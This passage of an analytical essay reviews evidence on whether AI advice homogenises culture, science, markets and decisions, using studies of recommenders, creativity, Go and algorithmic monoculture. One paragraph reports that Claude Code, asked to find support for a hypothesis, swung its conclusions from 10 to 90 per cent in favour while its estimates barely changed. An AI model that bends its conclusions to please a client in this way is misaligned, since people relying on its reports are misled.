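If F falls to £1,000, the number of designs rises about sevenfold, to 71, even though tastes have narrowed. But those designs would cover only half the original range, so shops would sell more kinds of chair but would no longer sell the strangest ones.

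In *Social Physics*, a manifesto for studying society with methods from physics, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) argue that global connectivity can homogenise some cultural practices but also give people access to more diversity and open new niches.

Even when design is cheap, there are still reasons to make things alike. An AI could draw a different house for every plot at almost no cost, but the builder would still save money by ordering identical windows, and the owner would want spare parts that fit. One-off goods might also look alike if the same AI designed them all. There seems to be little direct evidence yet on whether AI has changed the range of goods on sale or the look of new buildings, so this part of premise 3 rests mostly on economic reasoning.

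### Scientific forestry

Planners can make things alike even when customers don't ask for it. The best-known example comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the anthropologist James Scott explains why many well-meant state schemes failed. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, and the study-guide publisher SuperSummary both retell it. It begins in eighteenth-century Prussia, where peasants cut down whatever trees happened to grow in the woods:

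1. Reformers wanted the forests to produce as much timber as possible per unit of time.
2. They picked the species that scored highest on this measure, the Norway spruce.
3. They cleared the mixed woods and planted spruces in an evenly spaced grid, which made the trees easy to count and fell.
4. Yields rose at first, and other countries adopted German forestry as a standard.
5. After the second rotation (a rotation is the time from planting to felling, which takes decades), the soil's nutrient cycles broke down and yields dropped by 20 to 30 per cent.

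The reformers had left out the fungi, insects, mammals and other plants that kept the soil fertile. They had also left out the fodder, food and medicines that villagers gathered in the old woods, because none of these counted as timber. The soil damage was easy to miss, since it took more than one generation of trees to appear.

Scott's case is partly about power. According to the post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), he contrasts scientific forestry with villagers' local knowledge of the forest, and documents the ecological destruction that followed when Germans exported their methods to Southeast Asia. The post describes his view as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. Prussian officials could overrule people who knew the forest, but people can ignore an AI's advice.

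The foresters also simplified because they couldn't keep track of every oak, mushroom and beetle. A superintelligence might be able to manage a mixed wood tree by tree. It could also cope with local customs that officials found hard to use. SuperSummary gives Scott's example of a Malaysian villager who might describe a distance as "three rice-cookings". A state that wants to compare villages needs everyone to use the same units, but an AI could convert the local ones. A planner that can handle more complicated information has less need to simplify the world.

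A superintelligence could still plant rows of spruce if its objective left out the same things. Suppose that, compared with a mixed wood, spruce raises the first harvest by 20 per cent and lowers the next one, 80 years later, by 25 per cent. An owner who discounts the future by 4 per cent a year divides the later loss by 1.04⁸⁰, or about 23. The loss then counts as only about 1 per cent of a harvest, so spruce is far more profitable. An AI that maximised this owner's profit would plant it even if it could predict exactly what would happen to the soil. To get a different answer, somebody would have to include the soil, the villagers or later generations in the AI's objective.

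### Crops

Farming raises similar worries, though the evidence on AI is mostly expert judgement. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, judge that the spread of AI through sectors such as agriculture could harm biodiversity, erode local and Indigenous knowledge and make ecosystems and communities less resilient. They base this on a review of other work, illustrated with six interviews, two of them on agriculture. They say the interviews don't show how common these harms are, and that the risks are hard to quantify. Their warning is about biodiversity in general, so it doesn't show that AI has reduced the number of crop varieties farmers grow.

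This could happen because an AI has little data on rare varieties. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that today's large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Suppose the varieties of wheat in a region yield 5 tonnes a hectare on average, and the most popular one reliably yields 6. In two small trials on a dry hillside, a rare local wheat yielded 7. With so little data, a careful AI might give this result a weight of 0.4 and expect 5 + 0.4 × (7 − 5) = 5.8 tonnes. It would recommend the popular wheat, even if the local one was better on that hillside. Farmers who followed the advice wouldn't grow the local wheat, so they wouldn't produce the data that could correct it.

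A superintelligence could ask a few farmers to plant a strip of the rare wheat as a trial. However, a farmer who runs the trial takes the risk while the neighbours share the benefit, so an AI that serves each farmer separately might not recommend it to anyone. Better knowledge could also make crops more diverse. If an AI knew the soil, slope and water supply of every field, it could recommend different wheats for the hillside and the valley, unless the local mill wanted uniform wheat.

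### Restaurants and shops

There is more research on how recommendations concentrate demand. Fleder and Hosanagar found more variety for each person but less across the population. Kertész and colleagues call this pattern the "diversity paradox" and cite *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* by Gezici, Giannotti and colleagues (2024), which covers social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI. The original studies suggest that the paradox is real but depends on the algorithm and on what people are choosing.

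Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) point out in *The urban impact of AI* that only the companies that run recommendation platforms can observe the whole loop of recommendation, visit and retraining. They therefore simulated it, using 166,306 Foursquare check-ins that 1,083 people made at 23,459 places in New York in 2012 and 2013. They trained several recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the other 94, retraining every week. The simulation kept the type of place each person had really visited, such as a restaurant, but chose which one they went to. Simulated people followed a recommendation with a set probability, and otherwise returned to a familiar place or tried a new one. When they didn't follow a recommendation, their chance of trying a new place was 0.6 × S^(−0.21), where S is the number of places they had already visited, or about 26 per cent for someone who had visited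 50 places.

The strongest effect came from a deep-learning recommender called MultiVAE. When everyone always followed it, the average Gini coefficient of each person's visits fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so people spread their visits more evenly. But the Gini coefficient across all venues rose by about 47 per cent, to 0.7. One user who had mostly visited two places in western Midtown started going all over the city. Many of the places people started visiting were already popular, so people's habits became more alike.

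Another recommender, ItemKNN, suggests places that resemble those a person already visits. It spread each person's visits slightly more evenly and lowered the Gini coefficient across venues by about 7 per cent. Mauro and colleagues found similar patterns in Tokyo.

Weng and colleagues measured likeness between people more directly in their restaurant simulation. With the two algorithms that relied most on other people's visits, residents' choices of venue were 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar as in reality. Retraining the algorithms every week left 21 to 71 per cent of venues with no simulated visitors, compared with 5 to 30 per cent after training them only once. A venue that nobody visited for four months disappeared from the training data, so the algorithm stopped recommending it.

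These venues would not necessarily have closed. Weng and colleagues simulated 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each metropolitan area and left the real visits of at least 65,000 others unchanged, so a venue could lose every simulated resident and still have customers. In the main runs, simulated residents also followed a recommendation on every food trip, which real people don't do.

The researchers then tried to keep more venues in use by raising the scores of those with few recent visitors. In Boston this cut the share of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent and made the algorithms at most 15 per cent less accurate at predicting people's past choices. A more personal method, which matched each person's recommendations to how often they had chosen less popular places before, cut the share by at most 8.7 per cent. Less popular venues make up only a small part of most people's histories, so a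 list that reflects those histories contains few of them. Personalisation may therefore not keep small restaurants in business unless somebody also aims for variety across the city.

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of Amazon shopping by 1,021 people choosing among 1,448 categories of goods. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient across all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody always did. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between people's purchases more than doubled. In one example, raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent. Real households seem unlikely to stop replacing broken outlets because an app recommended something else, so the simulation probably exaggerates how far recommendations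 can change what people need.

The effect was much weaker for music. In a simulation of 366 users of the listening service Last.fm, the overlap between users' tastes rose by at most about 15 per cent, and with the ItemKNN algorithm it fell slightly. Barlacchi and colleagues think the effect was weaker because listeners had 9,254 artists to choose from and little in common to begin with.

### AI, markets and states

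Much of this sameness would exist without AI. Prussian foresters made forests uniform without computers, and chain shops, building codes and global trade have made many towns look alike. In the Amazon simulation, the Gini coefficient was already 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations, partly because Barlacchi and colleagues assumed that 40 per cent of the items people considered on their own were general bestsellers.

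Farrell and colleagues compare large AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also replace a complicated world with simple summaries, such as prices or GDP. These summaries are useful but leave things out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought trade would introduce people to different ways of life. Farrell and colleagues think large models could have either effect. They are writing about present models, which they think people wrongly treat as intelligent agents.

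The recommender studies are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because the programs in them learn mainly from what people have already chosen. A superintelligence could read an empty restaurant's menu, look at photographs of the food and work out who would like it. But the restaurant would still need enough customers nearby to pay its rent and staff, and AI can't reduce those costs as easily as the cost of designing a chair. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for places than for goods.

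## What studies of present AI systems show

Researchers can compare what people write, invent, study and play when they use today's AI and when they don't. Many of them find that with AI, each person's work improves but the group's work becomes more alike. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would steer different people towards similar behaviour.

Some of the studies seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which is how far a work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a set differ from each other. Premise 2 is about diversity. If a hundred painters all took up the same new style, every picture would be novel, but the set would have little diversity.

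### Stories and inventions

The most prominent early experiment was reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, by Doshi and Hauser (2024). In it, 293 online participants wrote short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Raters found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were significantly more similar to one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI's idea but the stories as a whole become less varied.

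Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with a method that many later studies also use. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Similar wording and tone can also raise the score, so a high score doesn't prove that two stories share a plot.

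Youngblood and colleagues describe a brainstorming experiment by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique, whereas 94 per cent of the ChatGPT-assisted ideas shared concepts with others. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

None of those nine people could have noticed the problem from their own work. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that each person's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with another creativity tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less diverse. Youngblood and colleagues attribute this to many people drawing from the same source, since each answer they get tends to be close to the source's most common ones.

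The loss can be larger when the AI does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. But these studies compare people with GPT-4 working alone, and few people let AI write a whole essay without adding anything of their own.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. To compare results on different scales, they calculated for each one, with a small correction for small samples:

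g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The effect size, g, is the difference between assisted and unassisted results, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary from person to person). AI assistance brought a modest gain in the creativity of people's work (g = 0.27) but a large loss in the diversity of their ideas (g = −0.86). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted result was more creative than about 61 per cent of unassisted results but less distinctive than about 80 per cent of them. The diversity figure comes from only six results and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.33 to −0.40, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

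Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), cited by Youngblood and colleagues, found that AI-assisted books grew from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025, and that new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, unlike in most of the experiments, but readers still gained overall because they had more moderately good books to choose from. Three times as many books could cover a wider range of subjects even if any two were more alike. It isn't clear that they do, because plots recur much more often in stories by language models than in stories by people.

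People can also narrow the range by what they choose to build on. Youngblood and two co-authors traced 130,882 lines of descent between images on Artbreeder, a website where users remix AI-generated images. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel pictures, even though novel ones led to more popular remixes, and the lines drifted towards a few common themes. The generator made some images easier to reach than others, but the users' taste for the familiar also contributed to the drift.

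### How the loss grows with the number of users

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone uses AI with a group in which nobody does. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens in between. Diversity, for them, is the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, both works come from users with probability x², both come from non-users with probability (1 − x)², and otherwise there is one of each. So:

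diversity = (1 − x)²D₀ + x²D₁ + 2x(1 − x)D₀₁

Here D₀ is the average difference between two unassisted works, D₁ between two assisted works, and D₀₁ between an assisted and an unassisted one. (If two works can only be the same or different, this measure equals 1 − 1/N, where N is the effective number of options.)

With invented values of 0.6 for D₀, 0.3 for D₁ and 0.65 for D₀₁, the formula gives:

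| Share of people using the AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In this example, the first people to use the AI don't reduce variety, because their work is similar to each other's but different from everyone else's. Half of the total loss comes when the last quarter of people start using it. A society could therefore adopt AI quite widely and notice little change, then lose variety quickly as the remaining people adopted it.

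Nguyen and colleagues measured the real values with eight creative tasks, four asking for very short stories and four for scientific hypotheses. They collected 50 answers to each task in each setting. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Unassisted people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a cloud sweeping across the galaxy, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Answers from the AI model Qwen3 included a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

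As the share of AI users rose, quality generally went up and diversity generally went down. Diversity fell most steeply on the assumption that users copy the AI's answer, and less when people edited the AI's draft or wrote a draft for the AI to finish. But copying also gave the best answers for the least effort, whereas people who wrote their own drafts saved hardly any time. People who only want a good answer quickly therefore have the most reason to copy, even though copying reduces diversity the most. The study assigned each participant to one way of working, so it doesn't show how many would choose to copy.

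Ideas stayed more diverse when people could discuss them back and forth with the AI, and when the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also found that varied personas can help, though its experiment had limited statistical power.

### Similar answers from rival companies

People might stay different if they consulted different companies' models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much those models' answers differ. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, meaning ones with many good answers, from real ChatGPT conversations. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and concentrated on 25, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request.

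Jiang and colleagues found that a single model tended to repeat itself. In 79 per cent of cases, its 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

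These scores make the answers seem more alike than they are, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Random answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, so they are a poor baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity.

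Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, calculated with a slightly different formula from the one given earlier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so answers on most subjects probably vary more.

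It isn't clear that people would do better. They have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and neither team has figures for how often people choose that comparison today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to measure this, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models. Some people in the unassisted groups of other online studies may also have secretly used AI, which would make those studies underestimate how much variety AI removes.

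Instructions can reduce the repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A company could add such an instruction without any effort from users, though Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

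Training may also favour answers that suit the average person. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, then compared their ratings with those of AI judges and of reward models, which are programs that developers use to score answers during training. Both matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed with one another. Training a model on such scores does little to teach it that some users would love an answer that others would hate.

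For premise 2, this means having several companies offers less protection than it seems. Two friends who consult different chatbots may get much the same suggestion. But the requests in these tests were short and included no information about the person asking, so the tests can't show how far the answers would diverge if the models were given detailed information about each friend.

### What scientists study

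AI seems to help scientists' careers while narrowing what they collectively study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and prompted less follow-on work. The paper suggests that AI draws scientists towards fields that already have plenty of data, where it tends to automate established work.

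This study covers scientists' careers over several eras of AI, so it is more relevant to the homogenisation argument than a study of an hour's brainstorming. But the scientists chose whether to use AI. Ambitious people in well-funded fields may be more likely both to adopt it and to publish a lot, so AI probably doesn't account for all of the career advantages. Self-selection could also explain some of the narrowing, if scientists in data-rich fields adopted AI because it was useful there.

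*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are more novel on average and also more cited. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem to conflict. A thousand biologists could each apply a new AI method to proteins, and all their papers would count as novel even if nobody studied other subjects, such as moss.

AI can also bring a wide range of methods to a single question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex, AI agents that write and run their own programs, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 research teams had already investigated this question with identical data. Each agent carried out the whole study 20 times, with no memory of its previous attempts.

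Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per attempt and Codex about 18, compared with about 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. None of the agents' models was identical to a human team's, but the agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

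However, an agent can try many methods in each attempt and still do much the same thing every time, and these agents' attempts were rather alike in two respects. The human teams planned to test between 4 and 21 combinations of outcome and immigration measure, whereas every attempt by either agent planned at least 14. Codex also used ordinary linear regression, the most common statistical method, in 95 per cent of its attempts. The study is still evidence against the idea that AI always settles on one standard method, at least when it has time to try many.

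The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its attempts that concluded in favour of it rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while its estimates barely changed. An AI that complies this readily could keep people different, because it would tell clients with opposite views that they were each right. But that diversity would come from bad advice, and the homogenisation argument assumes that the advice is good.

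### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go is the closest thing to a natural experiment on premise 2, because professional players have spent years learning from programs far better than they are. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. A strong program called Leela became publicly available in February 2017, and professionals soon relied on such programs to check their moves.

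*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assessed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used the superhuman Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

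Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the move in each game at which the sequence first differed from every earlier game in their data. Over the decades, this move had come later as past games accumulated, but after 2016 it began to come sooner. New moves also became better. They had been about 0.61 points worse than familiar moves on the researchers' index of quality, and this gap shrank to about 0.09.

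About 60 per cent of the moves in the data differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too, so the players weren't simply reciting the program's moves. They also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line, and they could hardly have memorised those replies.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Go players still differed from one another, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It looks at standard corner patterns, meaning the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total before Leela's release and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. The sum of the patterns' squared shares rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which means the effective number of patterns fell from roughly 200 to 20.

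The most popular new patterns had almost never appeared before, so players became both more original and more alike. This fits Shin and colleagues' result, because a game can combine two popular corner patterns in a way nobody has tried.

The best players converged more than the others. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi, Kang and colleagues think strong players learn more than weaker ones from a program whose moves come without explanations. Professionals now spend less time on the opening and more on the later stages, where games still diverge, so this convergence may not extend to the whole game.

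In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in how players open. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s. It then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, which began well before AlphaGo.

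People can make Go openings more alike without computers. Beheim describes a reply that had become popular by the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it a poor move, and professionals soon stopped playing it.

The two studies of openings may both be right. Beheim mainly measures the first two moves of the game, where there are only a few sensible choices, while Choi, Kang and colleagues follow eight moves in a corner. Programs could change how players continue without changing their first moves. Corner patterns had been stable for about 15 years, then changed suddenly just after the programs' release. That makes AI the most likely cause, although there was no comparison group of professionals without it.

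Go is a special case because nobody's taste affects which move is most likely to win. The game shows how quickly experts converge when they share an objective and a far better adviser, but it is much weaker evidence about choices like what to eat or whom to marry.

### From texts to lives

Nearly all these studies measure texts, research papers or game moves, so they may overstate or understate the effect on how people live. Lives may converge less than stories, because nine people can all invent the same castle but nine families can't rent the same flat. On the other hand, the experiments usually asked people to be creative. Someone choosing a pension or a sofa without that instruction may be more willing to take the standard answer.

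The studies are also short. Most of the experiments cover a single session, and the chat logs that Qiu and colleagues analysed span about a year. Over decades, people might tire of sameness and start to reward people who do something different. This seems more likely in fiction, where a novelist with bored readers has a reason to change, than in professional Go. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive, but professionals keep playing them because they need to win. People's work could also stay alike after they stop using AI, as it did in research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

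A more personal system would probably change the brainstorming results most. Those participants all used the same model, which had almost no information about them or about what it had told the others. An AI with access to the information that one inventor was a beekeeper and another a retired sailor could give each of them different starting ideas. If it also had a record of the eight castles it had already suggested, it could propose something else. The success of varied personas and mixed models supports this, though so far only in small creative tasks.

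Making AI more intelligent without giving it personal knowledge would probably help less, and might make things worse. People already got the best results by copying the AI in Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, so a better AI would give them more reason to copy. Rival companies' superintelligences would presumably also agree more often than today's models on questions with a right answer.

Superintelligence might reverse the narrowing of science or make it worse, depending on why scientists crowd into certain fields. If they choose the fields with the most data, a superintelligence that could run its own experiments might open up neglected fields. But if they choose the fields where they can publish fastest, a system that does what they ask might send even more of them there.

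The convergence in Go would probably remain, because it comes from a shared objective and a program that is good at meeting it. But how far choices converge also depends on how many good options there are. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* tracks how AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, chose its opening move. It began with no preference among the 20 possible moves, and by the end of training the variety in its choices was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for human games recorded before 1800 and 3.7 for top players at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero therefore ended with more variety than people, even though its choices narrowed during training while theirs widened over time. Where several options are about equally good, a very capable adviser may know of more of them than people do.

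## Whether sameness and self-sufficiency weaken a society

According to Premise 4, social complexity and dynamic order would weaken if people grew more alike by following the same advice. People might all make the same mistakes, stop trying new things, or have no good response to unexpected events. AI might also weaken a society by making people need each other less, even if they stayed very different.

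### Shared mistakes

A group can be right more often than any of its members if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose eleven councillors vote on whether a dam is safe, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least six of them are right is:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k councillors from eleven. The sum is about 92 per cent. If the councillors all follow one adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, their vote is also right 90 per cent of the time. That is slightly worse than 92 per cent, even though the adviser is much better than any councillor.

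Suppose eleven councillors decide independently, and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If they all follow an adviser who is right 99 per cent of the time, they make far fewer mistakes, but the chance that all eleven are wrong together rises from 0.3¹¹, or about 2 in a million, to 1 in 100. This is correlated error, in which many deciders make the same mistake at once because they rely on the same source.

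The difference hardly matters in a vote, because six wrong votes out of eleven do as much harm as eleven. It matters more when people act separately and those who succeed can help those who fail. Suppose eleven villages each choose a variety of wheat every year, with the same odds of being right. If they choose independently, 3.3 harvests fail in an average year, but some village nearly always has grain to share. If they all follow the adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time, each village loses its harvest only once in a hundred years on average, but they all lose it in the same year. The chance of at least one year in a century with no harvest anywhere is about 63 per cent if they follow the adviser and about 0.02 per cent if they choose independently.

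Following the adviser cuts the villages' losses to a thirtieth, so they should do it if they can store grain or buy it elsewhere, but not if they couldn't survive a single year without grain. Correlated error is therefore most worrying for rare disasters from which a society couldn't recover.

The comparison also makes people look better than they are, because their mistakes are related too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Suppose every councillor has an 80 per cent chance of being right on most questions, but a popular misconception cuts that to 30 per cent on a fifth of them. Each councillor is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the group does much worse than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

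| | Majority right | Average number wrong | All eleven wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 92% | 3.3 | 2 in a million |
| People with a shared misconception | 81% | 3.3 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Adviser right 90% of the time | 90% | 1.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Adviser right 99% of the time | 99% | 0.11 | 1 in 100 |

With the misconception, total failure is only two and a half times as likely under the 99 per cent adviser as without one. How much a society loses by sharing an adviser therefore depends heavily on how independent its people already were.

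### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even without a disaster. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own judgement or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

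If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up on the same list. If it has its own list, it gets a second opinion on everyone the first firm passed over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this second opinion can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. The proof needs two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is on average better than the second choice on that list. If π and σ are the rankings, and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the people whom π puts first and second, then E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.
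2. The firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a rival that makes more mistakes leaves better people behind.

When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own judgement puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

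| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it and get 123.6 each, when they could have had 124.1. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last about 12.7 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. When the two firms judge for themselves, they both miss her 11.6 per cent of the time.

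The loss in this example is tiny, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's figures are also modest. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the firms do about 4 per cent worse with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect never occurs under one common model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

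The paradox also disappears when the algorithm is much better than people, because its accuracy then outweighs the value of a second opinion. If the algorithm ranked the three candidates correctly every time, the firms would always hire the best two. The result is therefore less relevant to a superintelligence than to AI with a slight advantage over people. It could still apply to questions on which even a superintelligence has only a small advantage, such as which of two talented teenagers will become the better novelist.

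### Pooling many judgements into one

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain kind. They report a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. A firm can gain from information its rivals lack, so it has a reason to look for it.

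They also argue that one algorithm can combine many independent judgements. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates using either one ordinary shared estimate of each candidate, a separate estimate for each firm, or a shared average of the separate estimates. The average led to the best hires, separate estimates came a close second, and the ordinary shared estimate did worst. Firms with separate estimates each used only a small part of what they collectively knew, whereas firms sharing the average used all of it in every hiring decision.

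Pooling judgements makes people more accurate but doesn't stop them failing together. An adviser who polled the eleven independent villagers and reported the majority view would be right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for each villager alone. But if all eleven followed that adviser, all their harvests would fail about 8 per cent of the time. Pooling also requires independent judgements. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm, and if people stopped forming their own opinions, there would be none to collect.

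Even the advantage of having many separate judges depends on how often they make large errors. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which many firms each score candidates and make offers to everyone above a cutoff, so one very high score is enough to get a job. If large errors are rare enough, the best candidates end up with all the jobs as the number of firms grows. If large errors are common, the highest scores go to the luckiest candidates, and hiring becomes no better than picking at random.

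A related fear is that a shared algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. When the first firm hires its top candidate, the second can hire the runner-up. But if the shared ranking never changed, the same people could go without work year after year, and they might reasonably see less point in cooperating with everyone else.

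### Giving up too early

A shared adviser can also stop a society from finding out what works. Suppose a new treatment for back pain is better than the old one, but the first few patients who try it happen to do badly. If everyone can see the results and picks whichever treatment has the better record, nobody tries the new one again, so its record never improves.

Hedden and Raghavan simulate this with 1,000 people who choose one after another between two options. In one version, everybody learns from everybody else's results. In the others, people are split into separate groups and learn only from their own group's results. The more groups there are, the more often the combined results identify the better option. They also prove that separate groups do better than one large group if enough people take part. For example, if each group has a one in ten chance of dropping the better option,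 three groups that learn independently have only a one in a thousand chance of all dropping it.

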